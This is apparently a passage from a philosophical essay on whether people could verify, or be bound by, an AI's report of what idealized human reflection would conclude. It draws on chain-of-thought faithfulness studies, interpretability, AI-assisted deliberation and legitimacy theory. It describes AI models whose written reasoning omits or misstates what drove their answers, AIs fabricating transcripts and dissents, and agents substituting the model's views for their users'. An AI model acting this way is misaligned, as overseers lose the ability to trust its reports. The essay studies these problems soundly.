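| Part of the record | What an AI could supply | What outsiders still could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Membership and selection | A list of the people it modelled and its data on each | Whether the models resemble the people |
| Evidence heard | The briefing material | What the AI had absorbed in training |
| Order of business | A log of when each argument came up | Which order the definition intended |
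| Reasons | Its written reasoning | Whether this reasoning drove the answer |
| Votes | A count of simulated answers | Whether real people would have answered the same way |
| Dissents | Arguments against the conclusion | Whether anyone would still hold them after reflection |
| Transcripts | Simulated discussions | Whether the answer depended on them |
| Responses to objections | A reply to every objection | Whether any objection could have changed the answer |

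An AI's record would be better than a human one in some ways. Greenspan's private visits to other governors left no transcript, but an AI's developers could log every step of a simulated discussion. Outsiders with access to the program could also remove one argument and run the discussion again, which nobody can do with the Warnock Committee's discussions.

In other ways the AI's record would be worse. Journalists could ask Warnock what she had been thinking. If they questioned a simulated member, the AI would write the reply, and it could write an equally fluent one for a member it had invented after reaching its answer. The evidence is also harder to list, because a language model draws on its training data as well as on the briefing. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that users cannot tell which training material influenced a particular answer.

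### Records of events and descriptions of them

A committee's minutes are evidence of what it did because somebody wrote them at a meeting that took place. The log of an AI's computation likewise records steps the computer performed, but the AI's report is about a reflection that nobody carried out.

A transcript of simulated people talking can be a record of how an AI reached its answer, or something the AI made up afterwards. Suppose one AI has 10,000 simulated people discuss the galaxies and reports that 8,000 of them favour waiting. The transcripts are part of its computation, so a mistake in them can make the answer wrong. A second AI gets 80% by extending trends in opinion surveys, then makes up transcripts to match. Readers might be unable to tell the two sets apart, although the second had no effect on the answer.

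Auditors who can run the program could tell them apart by removing the most persuasive arguments and checking whether the total changes. A proof of faithful execution could also confirm which program the developers ran. But even the first AI's transcripts only record what its models of people did.

Simulated dissents are especially easy to misread. When three members of the Warnock Committee opposed all embryo research, readers learned that three people who had heard the evidence were still against it. An AI can write a dissent from any conclusion on request, so its dissent is no evidence of how many people would agree. Its argument may still be good, and readers can assess it like any other.

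### Whether the written reasoning drove the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a standard definition of faithfulness, under which a chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. A chain of thought can be unfaithful because it includes reasons that played no part in that process or leaves out something that did.

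Researchers often test for omissions with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study, which tested only one kind of hint and found that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without this training.

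Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains several of them. Researchers can ask for an answer without reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text. They can also insert a mistake, which should affect the answer if the model relies on the written reasoning.

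*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. The second finding is mildly encouraging, since working out centuries of reflection step by step would take a lot of reasoning. But a model can also answer the question about the galaxies immediately, from opinions in its training data, and the steps it writes may then play no part in producing the answer.

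Recent progress hasn't clearly made this easier, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Auditors can test particular reasons in the AI's report. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing whatever the model called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the AI writes that people would wait mainly because settlement is irreversible, auditors can ask the question again about settlements that people could remove completely. If support for waiting stays at 80%, irreversibility was not the main reason. If it falls to 40%, irreversibility mattered, but the AI may have left out other reasons that mattered as much.

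Even faithful reasoning might not contain the reasons people want. The Warnock Committee's report gives the committee's own reasons for the 14-day limit, whereas the AI's reasoning explains a prediction. If support for caution had risen in every survey since 1990, the AI could predict from that trend that people would favour waiting. That might accurately explain how it got 80%, but it would give nobody a reason to wait. People would also need the reflecting people's reasons, which the AI would have to predict too.

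An honest account of the prediction would still help people check it. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* proposes that AIs state the patterns they rely on as separate claims, each with its evidence and limits, and that people record which claims they have checked. Psychologists could then test a claim such as "people become more cautious about irreversible choices as they learn more", at least over months or years.

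### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model computes without relying on what it writes. For example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in their paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

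In this case the researchers could show that the model's explanation was wrong, and auditors might be able to do the same for part of a report on idealized reflection. They are much further from being able to produce the missing record. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* cites research suggesting that models store facts in specific places but spread patterns of reasoning across the network, which makes the patterns harder to inspect. A forecast of centuries of reflection would depend mostly on these patterns.

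### Judging moral work by how people produced it

One could object that none of this matters if the AI's arguments are good. An argument is equally sound whether someone thought of it themselves or got it from a chatbot, so readers should examine the argument and ignore its origin.

Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, replies that this assumes ethics aims at truths that arguments can establish, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Expressivists, for example, think that moral claims express attitudes instead of reporting facts, so they have reason to care how someone formed and tested a commitment. A tradition from Socrates to Kierkegaard and Nietzsche treats philosophy as partly an examination of the philosopher's own life. Loi therefore wants AI-assisted work in ethics to come with a record of what the human contributed, how the work developed,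 and whether the human understood and endorsed the result. He accepts that simple arguments with clear premises may not need one.

Loi is right that philosophers disagree about what ethics is, but it doesn't follow that a valid argument gets weaker when readers learn that an AI wrote it. Someone convinced by the AI's argument for leaving the galaxies alone can defend it as her own.

The objection fails for a different reason when applied to the AI's report, which is a prediction. Nobody can confirm that 80% of extrapolated humanity would accept an argument's conclusion just by thinking hard about the argument. Readers need to know how the AI got the figure, as they would with an opinion poll. The process therefore matters here even if Loi is wrong about ethics in general.

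Loi also recognizes that an AI could fabricate the record of a process, including a plausible number of human corrections. AI models drafted much of his paper and its documentation under his direction, and he leaves readers to judge whether the documentation is adequate. He hopes reviewers with different ideas of good philosophy will look for different things, so no single forgery can satisfy them all. But this protection disappears if one idea of good philosophy comes to dominate the profession. Auditors of a report on idealized reflection would have a better safeguard if they could run the program themselves and compare the logs.

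### Yudkowsky's case for keeping the reasons hidden

Yudkowsky worried that an AI running CEV would harm people by displaying its reasoning, and this worry applies even if the record is truthful. If people got used to asking their extrapolated volitions instead of inventing their own philosophies, they might one day be told that asking is the only way they know to answer anything.

CEV extrapolates how people think through moral questions, so someone who has always looked up the answers gives it much less to extrapolate from. Yudkowsky also denied that a CEV would have any moral authority, and he felt no obligation to change his opinions to match its conclusions. An AI that displayed its reasons might encourage people to treat it as a god whose opinions they ought to share.

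He does not apply this consistently. He wanted any rules that a CEV set for the world to be simple enough for people to learn and understand. He could imagine handing the world to a volition that nobody understands, but only for a comprehensible reason. His imaginary Last Judge also reads the philosophical justifications before deciding. He may have meant the silence mainly for an AI that is already running, not for the people who check it before launch.

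His worry seems strongest for an AI that answers moral questions all day. A single published record can instead give people something to think about. The Warnock Committee's readers could argue about twinning because the committee gave reasons along with its number. But a persuasive AI's reasons can change people's minds even when its answer is wrong, so publishing them can also do harm.

Developers could publish the definition, the data, the logs and the results of every failed test, and show the AI's arguments for its conclusion only to auditors. This would let outsiders look for errors without exposing everyone to the AI's advocacy. But logs of a simulated discussion contain arguments too, and the public would have to trust the auditors' account of anything withheld.

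### Letting people criticize and vote on what an AI drafts

Developers can also use an AI to help real people deliberate, which leaves a record of real votes. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. A typical group of five dealt with one question in about 15 minutes:

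1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose which drafts to show.
3. The members ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts. The members ranked those too, then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

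In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with statements by a human mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. They couldn't revise their statements in response to criticism, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done if they had.

The criticisms improved the machine's statements. In the three main groups of participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They also ranked revised statements higher than ones from a version of the machine that was not given their criticisms, so the improvement did not come only from the extra time and effort. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their views had about that share of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

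Groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. In a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%.

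None of this shows that the groups reached better conclusions. The machine does not check facts, the virtual assembly heard no experts, and the developers had trained the machine to win people's endorsement.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design puts too much value on agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but participants still can't question each other directly, as members of citizens' assemblies can.

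The most useful feature for verification is that the people the AI describes are present to correct it. A member knows what she meant by her opinion and can say when the draft misrepresents it. Organizers can measure the AI's errors by comparing the ranking it predicted for her with the one she gives. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests showing people these predictions and letting them correct any mistakes immediately.

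This gets harder as groups grow, because nobody can easily tell whether a statement that combines 1,000 opinions includes some that the AI made up. The same essay proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The AI would draft a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everyone. Members could inspect the statements at each level and see where their view was left out.

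*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a design with less human involvement. On its public platform, AI agents interview users, then write opinions and rank statements for them while they are away. Users can correct or withdraw anything an agent has submitted, and a weekly email shows them an action that might have misrepresented them. They have reason to check, because opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, averaging 0.745 versus 0.649 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents were partly replacing their users' views with the model's own. Simulated people might also sound alike for this reason, and they could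 not object to being misrepresented.

An AI that reports on idealized reflection could use such a body to check its starting point. If it has misjudged what people now think about settling space, the members can correct it, and their corrections and votes would be a real record. They have less of an advantage in judging later stages of the reflection, because none of them has special knowledge of what she herself would think after 300 years of it.

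## Whether an answer that is correct but cannot be verified may bind people

Suppose the AI correctly reports that 80% of extrapolated humanity would leave most reachable galaxies unsettled for a thousand years, but nobody can confirm this. A company has a probe ready to launch, and its owners think the report is nonsense. A minister who believes the report wants to stop the launch. When the owners ask what gives her the right, she replies that the AI is correct. Her reply may be true and still not explain why she has the right to stop them.

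The political philosopher David Estlund (2007) distinguishes authority from legitimacy in *Democratic Authority*. Authority is the moral power to put people under an obligation by commanding them. Legitimacy means that the state may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. The minister needs both, because the owners have no duty to obey an order that lacks authority, and she does wrong if she sends the police to enforce one that lacks legitimacy.

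Neither is the same as being worth believing. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses law made by AI, points out that a theoretical authority offers reasons for belief and a practical authority offers reasons for action. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) asks whether users should let a reliable AI's output replace their own judgement, which is a question about belief. The owners could believe the report and still deny that it obliges them to ground their probe.

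### Three accounts of what makes a decision binding

On a correctness theory, a decision binds people because it is right. The AI's answer, if correct, would bind the owners even though nobody can check it. But people who disagree about what is right would also disagree about which commands to obey. A looser version, instrumentalism, gives authority to whatever procedure gets the best results overall. People can judge a procedure's results from its track record, if it has one.

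On a purely procedural theory, a decision binds people because they made it fairly, whether or not it is right. Estlund objects that a coin toss is also fair, since it gives everyone the same influence (none), and it costs much less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, so people must want more than fairness from a vote. He thinks they expect voters' views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

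His own theory, epistemic proceduralism, combines the two ideas. On this view, a decision has authority if it comes from a procedure that is acceptable to the people it binds and tends to get things right, even if that decision is wrong.

Estlund uses the jury as his model. If a jury convicts an innocent man after a proper trial, the jailer still has a duty not to release him. If it acquits a guilty one, his neighbours may not punish him themselves. Verdicts wouldn't have this authority if juries decided at random, so the evidence, cross-examination and deliberation are part of what makes them binding. Estlund says the same of a tax law that charges someone more than is just, provided parliament passed it after open debate. He accepts that some decisions are too unjust to bind anyone, though he doesn't say exactly where the limit is.

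Suppose the jailer has a machine that is always right about guilt, although nobody can confirm this, and it reports that a prisoner is innocent. On the strict correctness theory, the jailer should open the cell, while on Estlund's theory he should take the report to an appeal court. Estlund's answer seems better, because a jailer with a faulty machine would feel just as entitled to open cells, but it leaves an innocent man in prison while the court decides.

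### Estlund's argument, applied to a computed answer

The argument against rule by experts has four steps:

1. *Knowing best doesn't make someone the boss.* A surgeon may operate because the patient consents, not because the surgeon knows more. Most people have never consented to their government, so it needs some other basis for its authority, and expertise is a tempting one. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The AI may know what people would conclude about the galaxies, but that doesn't settle who may stop the probe.
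2. *A justification for rule must be acceptable to all qualified points of view.* Some objections carry no weight, such as those of people who think their race should rule others. But a view can be mistaken and still qualified. Even if the pope knew God's will, it wouldn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The probe's owners may likewise be wrong about the AI without losing their right to object.
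3. *Claims to superior moral knowledge are open to qualified objection.* Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done. Reasonable people disagree about who they are, and would disagree about an AI too.
4. *Authority goes to a procedure that people can defend publicly and that does better than chance.* It doesn't have to be the most accurate one. Estlund conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement would serve justice better in a way that every qualified view could accept. An AI could be much more accurate than a parliament and still lack the parliament's authority.

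Developers could provide strong evidence for part of the AI's reliability by proving that it ran the stated program and publishing its scores on real deliberations. Someone who dismissed this evidence without giving a reason would be unreasonable, like a voter who rejects every recount. But a reasonable person could still doubt that success with three-day panels carries over to a thousand years of reflection.

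She could also reject the definition. If she believes that moral truth comes from revelation, she can grant that the AI calculated perfectly and still deny that centuries of human reflection lead to the truth. Her objection resembles the atheist's objection to the pope, and no amount of testing would answer it. A parliament could still vote to adopt the definition and promise to follow the result, but the result would then get its authority from the vote, and a later parliament could repeal the promise.

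An AI may not even do better than chance. Estlund points out that people with systematically bad views can do worse than chance. An AI that learned from their books could too.

Estlund imagines an ideal deliberation in which everyone has equal time, aims at the common good and recognizes good arguments. He thinks it would tend to find the right answer, but he doesn't think the participants' agreement would make an answer right. So even if an AI correctly reported what ideal deliberators would conclude, their conclusion could be wrong.

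### Whether an extrapolated wish counts as consent

Supporters of CEV can say, as the pope cannot, that the answer is what the owners themselves would want if they knew more, not someone else's doctrine. In a sense, then, the owners have agreed to it.

John Locke argued similarly that people consent to a state by enjoying its benefits. Estlund answers that you can't consent without realizing it, because the point of asking for consent is to let you decide. The owners haven't decided anything merely because imaginary versions of them would. Even if they are wrong to refuse, others may not override them, just as I may not take your car if you refuse to lend it to me when you ought to.

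Estlund thinks authority is different, because it only puts people under obligations and doesn't interfere with their bodies or property. Suppose I have helped you a great deal lately, and I badly need you to help clean my garage under my direction. If you would be wrong to refuse, he argues, you have to follow my instructions as though you had agreed. He calls this normative consent, and it would not allow me to force you.

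He uses the idea to explain why juries and democracies have authority over people who never agreed to them. A world without public criminal justice would be a humanitarian disaster, so everyone has a duty to help prevent it. People's commitment to obeying the courts is also valuable in itself. Anyone asked to make that commitment would be wrong to refuse.

This argument could also favour the AI. If the AI served justice better than parliament does, perhaps people would be wrong to refuse its authority too. Estlund could reply that qualified people would dispute whether it did, so normative consent doesn't avoid the requirement of acceptability. Normative consent also depends on what the owners ought to agree to today, which a correct prediction of what they would want after centuries of reflection doesn't establish.

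Prendergast raises the possibility that, if what is right depends on people's attitudes, a theory that bases legitimacy on the right decision may really base it on people's will. This would favour the AI, because a correct report about idealized wishes might then count as a report of what people will. But someone would still have to show that legitimacy depends on people's idealized will rather than their actual will. Actual people can change their minds about who governs them, but they have no way to make their idealized selves withdraw permission.

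### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government that algorithms organize and constrain. He argues that a procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both. If a program picks people for tax audits, they must be able to examine and criticize the factors it uses, even if they know it is good at finding tax evaders.

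Human review may not solve the problem. The reviewers may be unable to understand the program. If only a few experts can understand it, everyone else has to defer to them, and government by experts replaces government by algorithm. Danaher still doesn't recommend getting rid of such systems, because they may catch more tax evaders and avoid some human prejudices, and he thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures.

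Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, proposes a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them have the right to govern and do so in the proper way. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. The town did choose him, but he can't prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give him authority and failed. The minister's position is similar, because her claim rests on a fact that nobody can establish.

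Lazar thinks people need to know which rules and data the system used, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether small changes would reverse the result, and who authorized whom. They don't need an explanation of every calculation. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. An explanation of its decisions showed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. An AI's developers could publish much of the information Lazar asks for.

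Supplying the reasons for the answer would be harder, and Lazar thinks people need some access to those as well. He compares two people who make the same successful choices. One follows a horoscope and gets lucky, while the other understands why the choices are good, so the first is less self-determining. A society that left the galaxies alone because of an unexplained 80% would be like the horoscope reader, even if the figure was correct.

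Patients reasonably accept treatments that work for unknown reasons, and some critics take this to show that accuracy matters more than explanation. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in randomized trials, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors, who share their interest in a cure. Neither reason applies easily to the AI's report, because nobody can run a trial on centuries of reflection and the AI's developer may have interests of its own.

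Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of people's rights and of duties owed to them, and that algorithms may not have such duties in the relevant sense. Even if the AI has no such duties, the minister is a human official and owes the owners an explanation if she enforces its answer.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even with full access to it. Better tools might solve the first problem. Rost considers the second a structural failure of legitimacy, but suggests that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority might offer a way around it. On Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge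 whether it does by the authority's record, without following its reasoning. Stephen Darwall accuses Raz of confusing expertise with authority, and Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, defends Raz.

People can judge a central bank this way because they can compare inflation with its target. Rost doubts that they could do the same with a vastly more capable AI. It might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people use to judge it.

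*The Death of the Legal Author* explains that Raz's theory also requires that people can tell what a command says without weighing the reasons behind it. The command "Leave most reachable galaxies unsettled" fails this test if nobody knows whether a robotic probe counts as settlement. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns more generally that AI could write laws that people cannot follow in practice.

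### The victims of refusing a correct answer

Defenders of rule by the knowledgeable can reply that Estlund's caution causes harm. If the AI correctly reports that people, on reflection, would abolish some cruel practice, and parliament takes twenty years to agree, the victims keep suffering in the meantime. They may be infants or animals, who can't raise a qualified objection to the delay.

Estlund's partial answer is that some laws are too unjust to bind. In 1800, nobody needed an AI's authority to defy the laws that protected slavery, and objections based on racial superiority would have carried no weight. But when a wrong is less extreme, his theory requires people to obey the law while they argue against it. Lazar allows that a sufficiently good end can justify using power without proper authority, if there is no less objectionable way to achieve it. That might cover stopping a launch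 that would kill millions of people, but it is much harder to apply to a policy that lasts a thousand years, because there is time to persuade people.

The objection also assumes that officials would enforce only correct answers. But they don't know which answers are correct, so any permission to enforce unverified answers also covers wrong ones, and enforcing those harms people too.

Other critics think Estlund cares too much about correctness. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, holds that a democratic decision is legitimate if the process was politically and epistemically fair. This view uses no independent standard for good outcomes. A fair vote to launch the probe would then be legitimate whatever the AI had found. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* replies that purely procedural theories fail and that Peter's version doesn't escape the objections to them.

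In a later book, *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter argues that legitimacy depends both on respect for citizens' will and on how decision-makers respond to evidence, for example about climate change. On this view, a parliament could lose some legitimacy by ignoring the AI's report, but only if the report is good evidence, which depends on how well people have tested the AI on similar questions.

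### From advice to direct execution

Instead of enforcing the report herself, the minister could present it to an assembly as advice or put it to a vote as a proposal. People could also give the AI more power by letting it veto launches or carry out its conclusions directly. The more the AI decides, the more verification people need, but the three kinds of theory differ on what people need to verify. On a strict correctness theory, a right answer binds people in all these cases, and verification only determines whether anyone is justified in acting on it.

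| Use | Correctness theories | Pure proceduralism | Epistemic proceduralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to an assembly | Some evidence that the AI does better than guessing | Openness about who built the AI and how | Published scores on real deliberations, with their limits |
| Proposal for ratification | Evidence that the proposal is better than the alternatives | A fair vote without manipulation | A fair vote, with test results and objections that voters can examine |
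| Veto | Evidence that the AI makes fewer serious mistakes than the body it blocks | Authorization that people can withdraw | Authorization, plus evidence of reliability on this type of question that all qualified views can accept |
| Direct execution | Very strong evidence, especially if mistakes are permanent | Authorization and a working override | Authorization, a working override, and publicly acceptable evidence for both the definition and the computation |

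In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that uses a secret method to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. The score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and it had to come with warnings about the program's limitations. Rost points out that keeping such a system advisory works only while judges can still form an independent view.

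*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) accepts AI-made summaries of collective judgement as tools for self-discovery but opposes making them binding. It asks who would feel qualified to resist a judgement that people consider superintelligent. An assembly could reduce the risk of such deference by debating the galaxies and recording a provisional vote before hearing the AI's answer.

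If the assembly then ratifies a ban on settlement, the ban gets its authority from the vote. On Estlund's theory, it can bind the probe's owners even if the AI was wrong, so people have to verify that the vote was sound but don't have to verify the 80%. Verifying the vote is difficult if the AI can talk voters into accepting wrong answers. The assembly should also be able to amend the proposal, because whoever writes the only option on the ballot has a great deal of power.

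Estlund opposes giving any single person a veto over democratic decisions, because it protects the status quo whether or not the status quo is just. An AI's veto would have the same fault, though it may look like the cautious choice. A veto that delays the launch for six months, and that the assembly can override, needs much less evidence to justify it than a permanent one. The assembly could authorize it to give itself a chance to reconsider, without accepting that the AI knows best.

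Nobody can yet supply the evidence that epistemic proceduralism requires for direct execution. Rost describes a more limited arrangement, in which the AI has authority over one specified domain, human institutions can override it, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Ancient Rome similarly limited its dictators to six months. But renewal is only a formality unless people have new information. If they reviewed the ban on settlement every ten years, they would learn how the waiting had gone, but very little about whether the AI had correctly computed the outcome of centuries of reflection.
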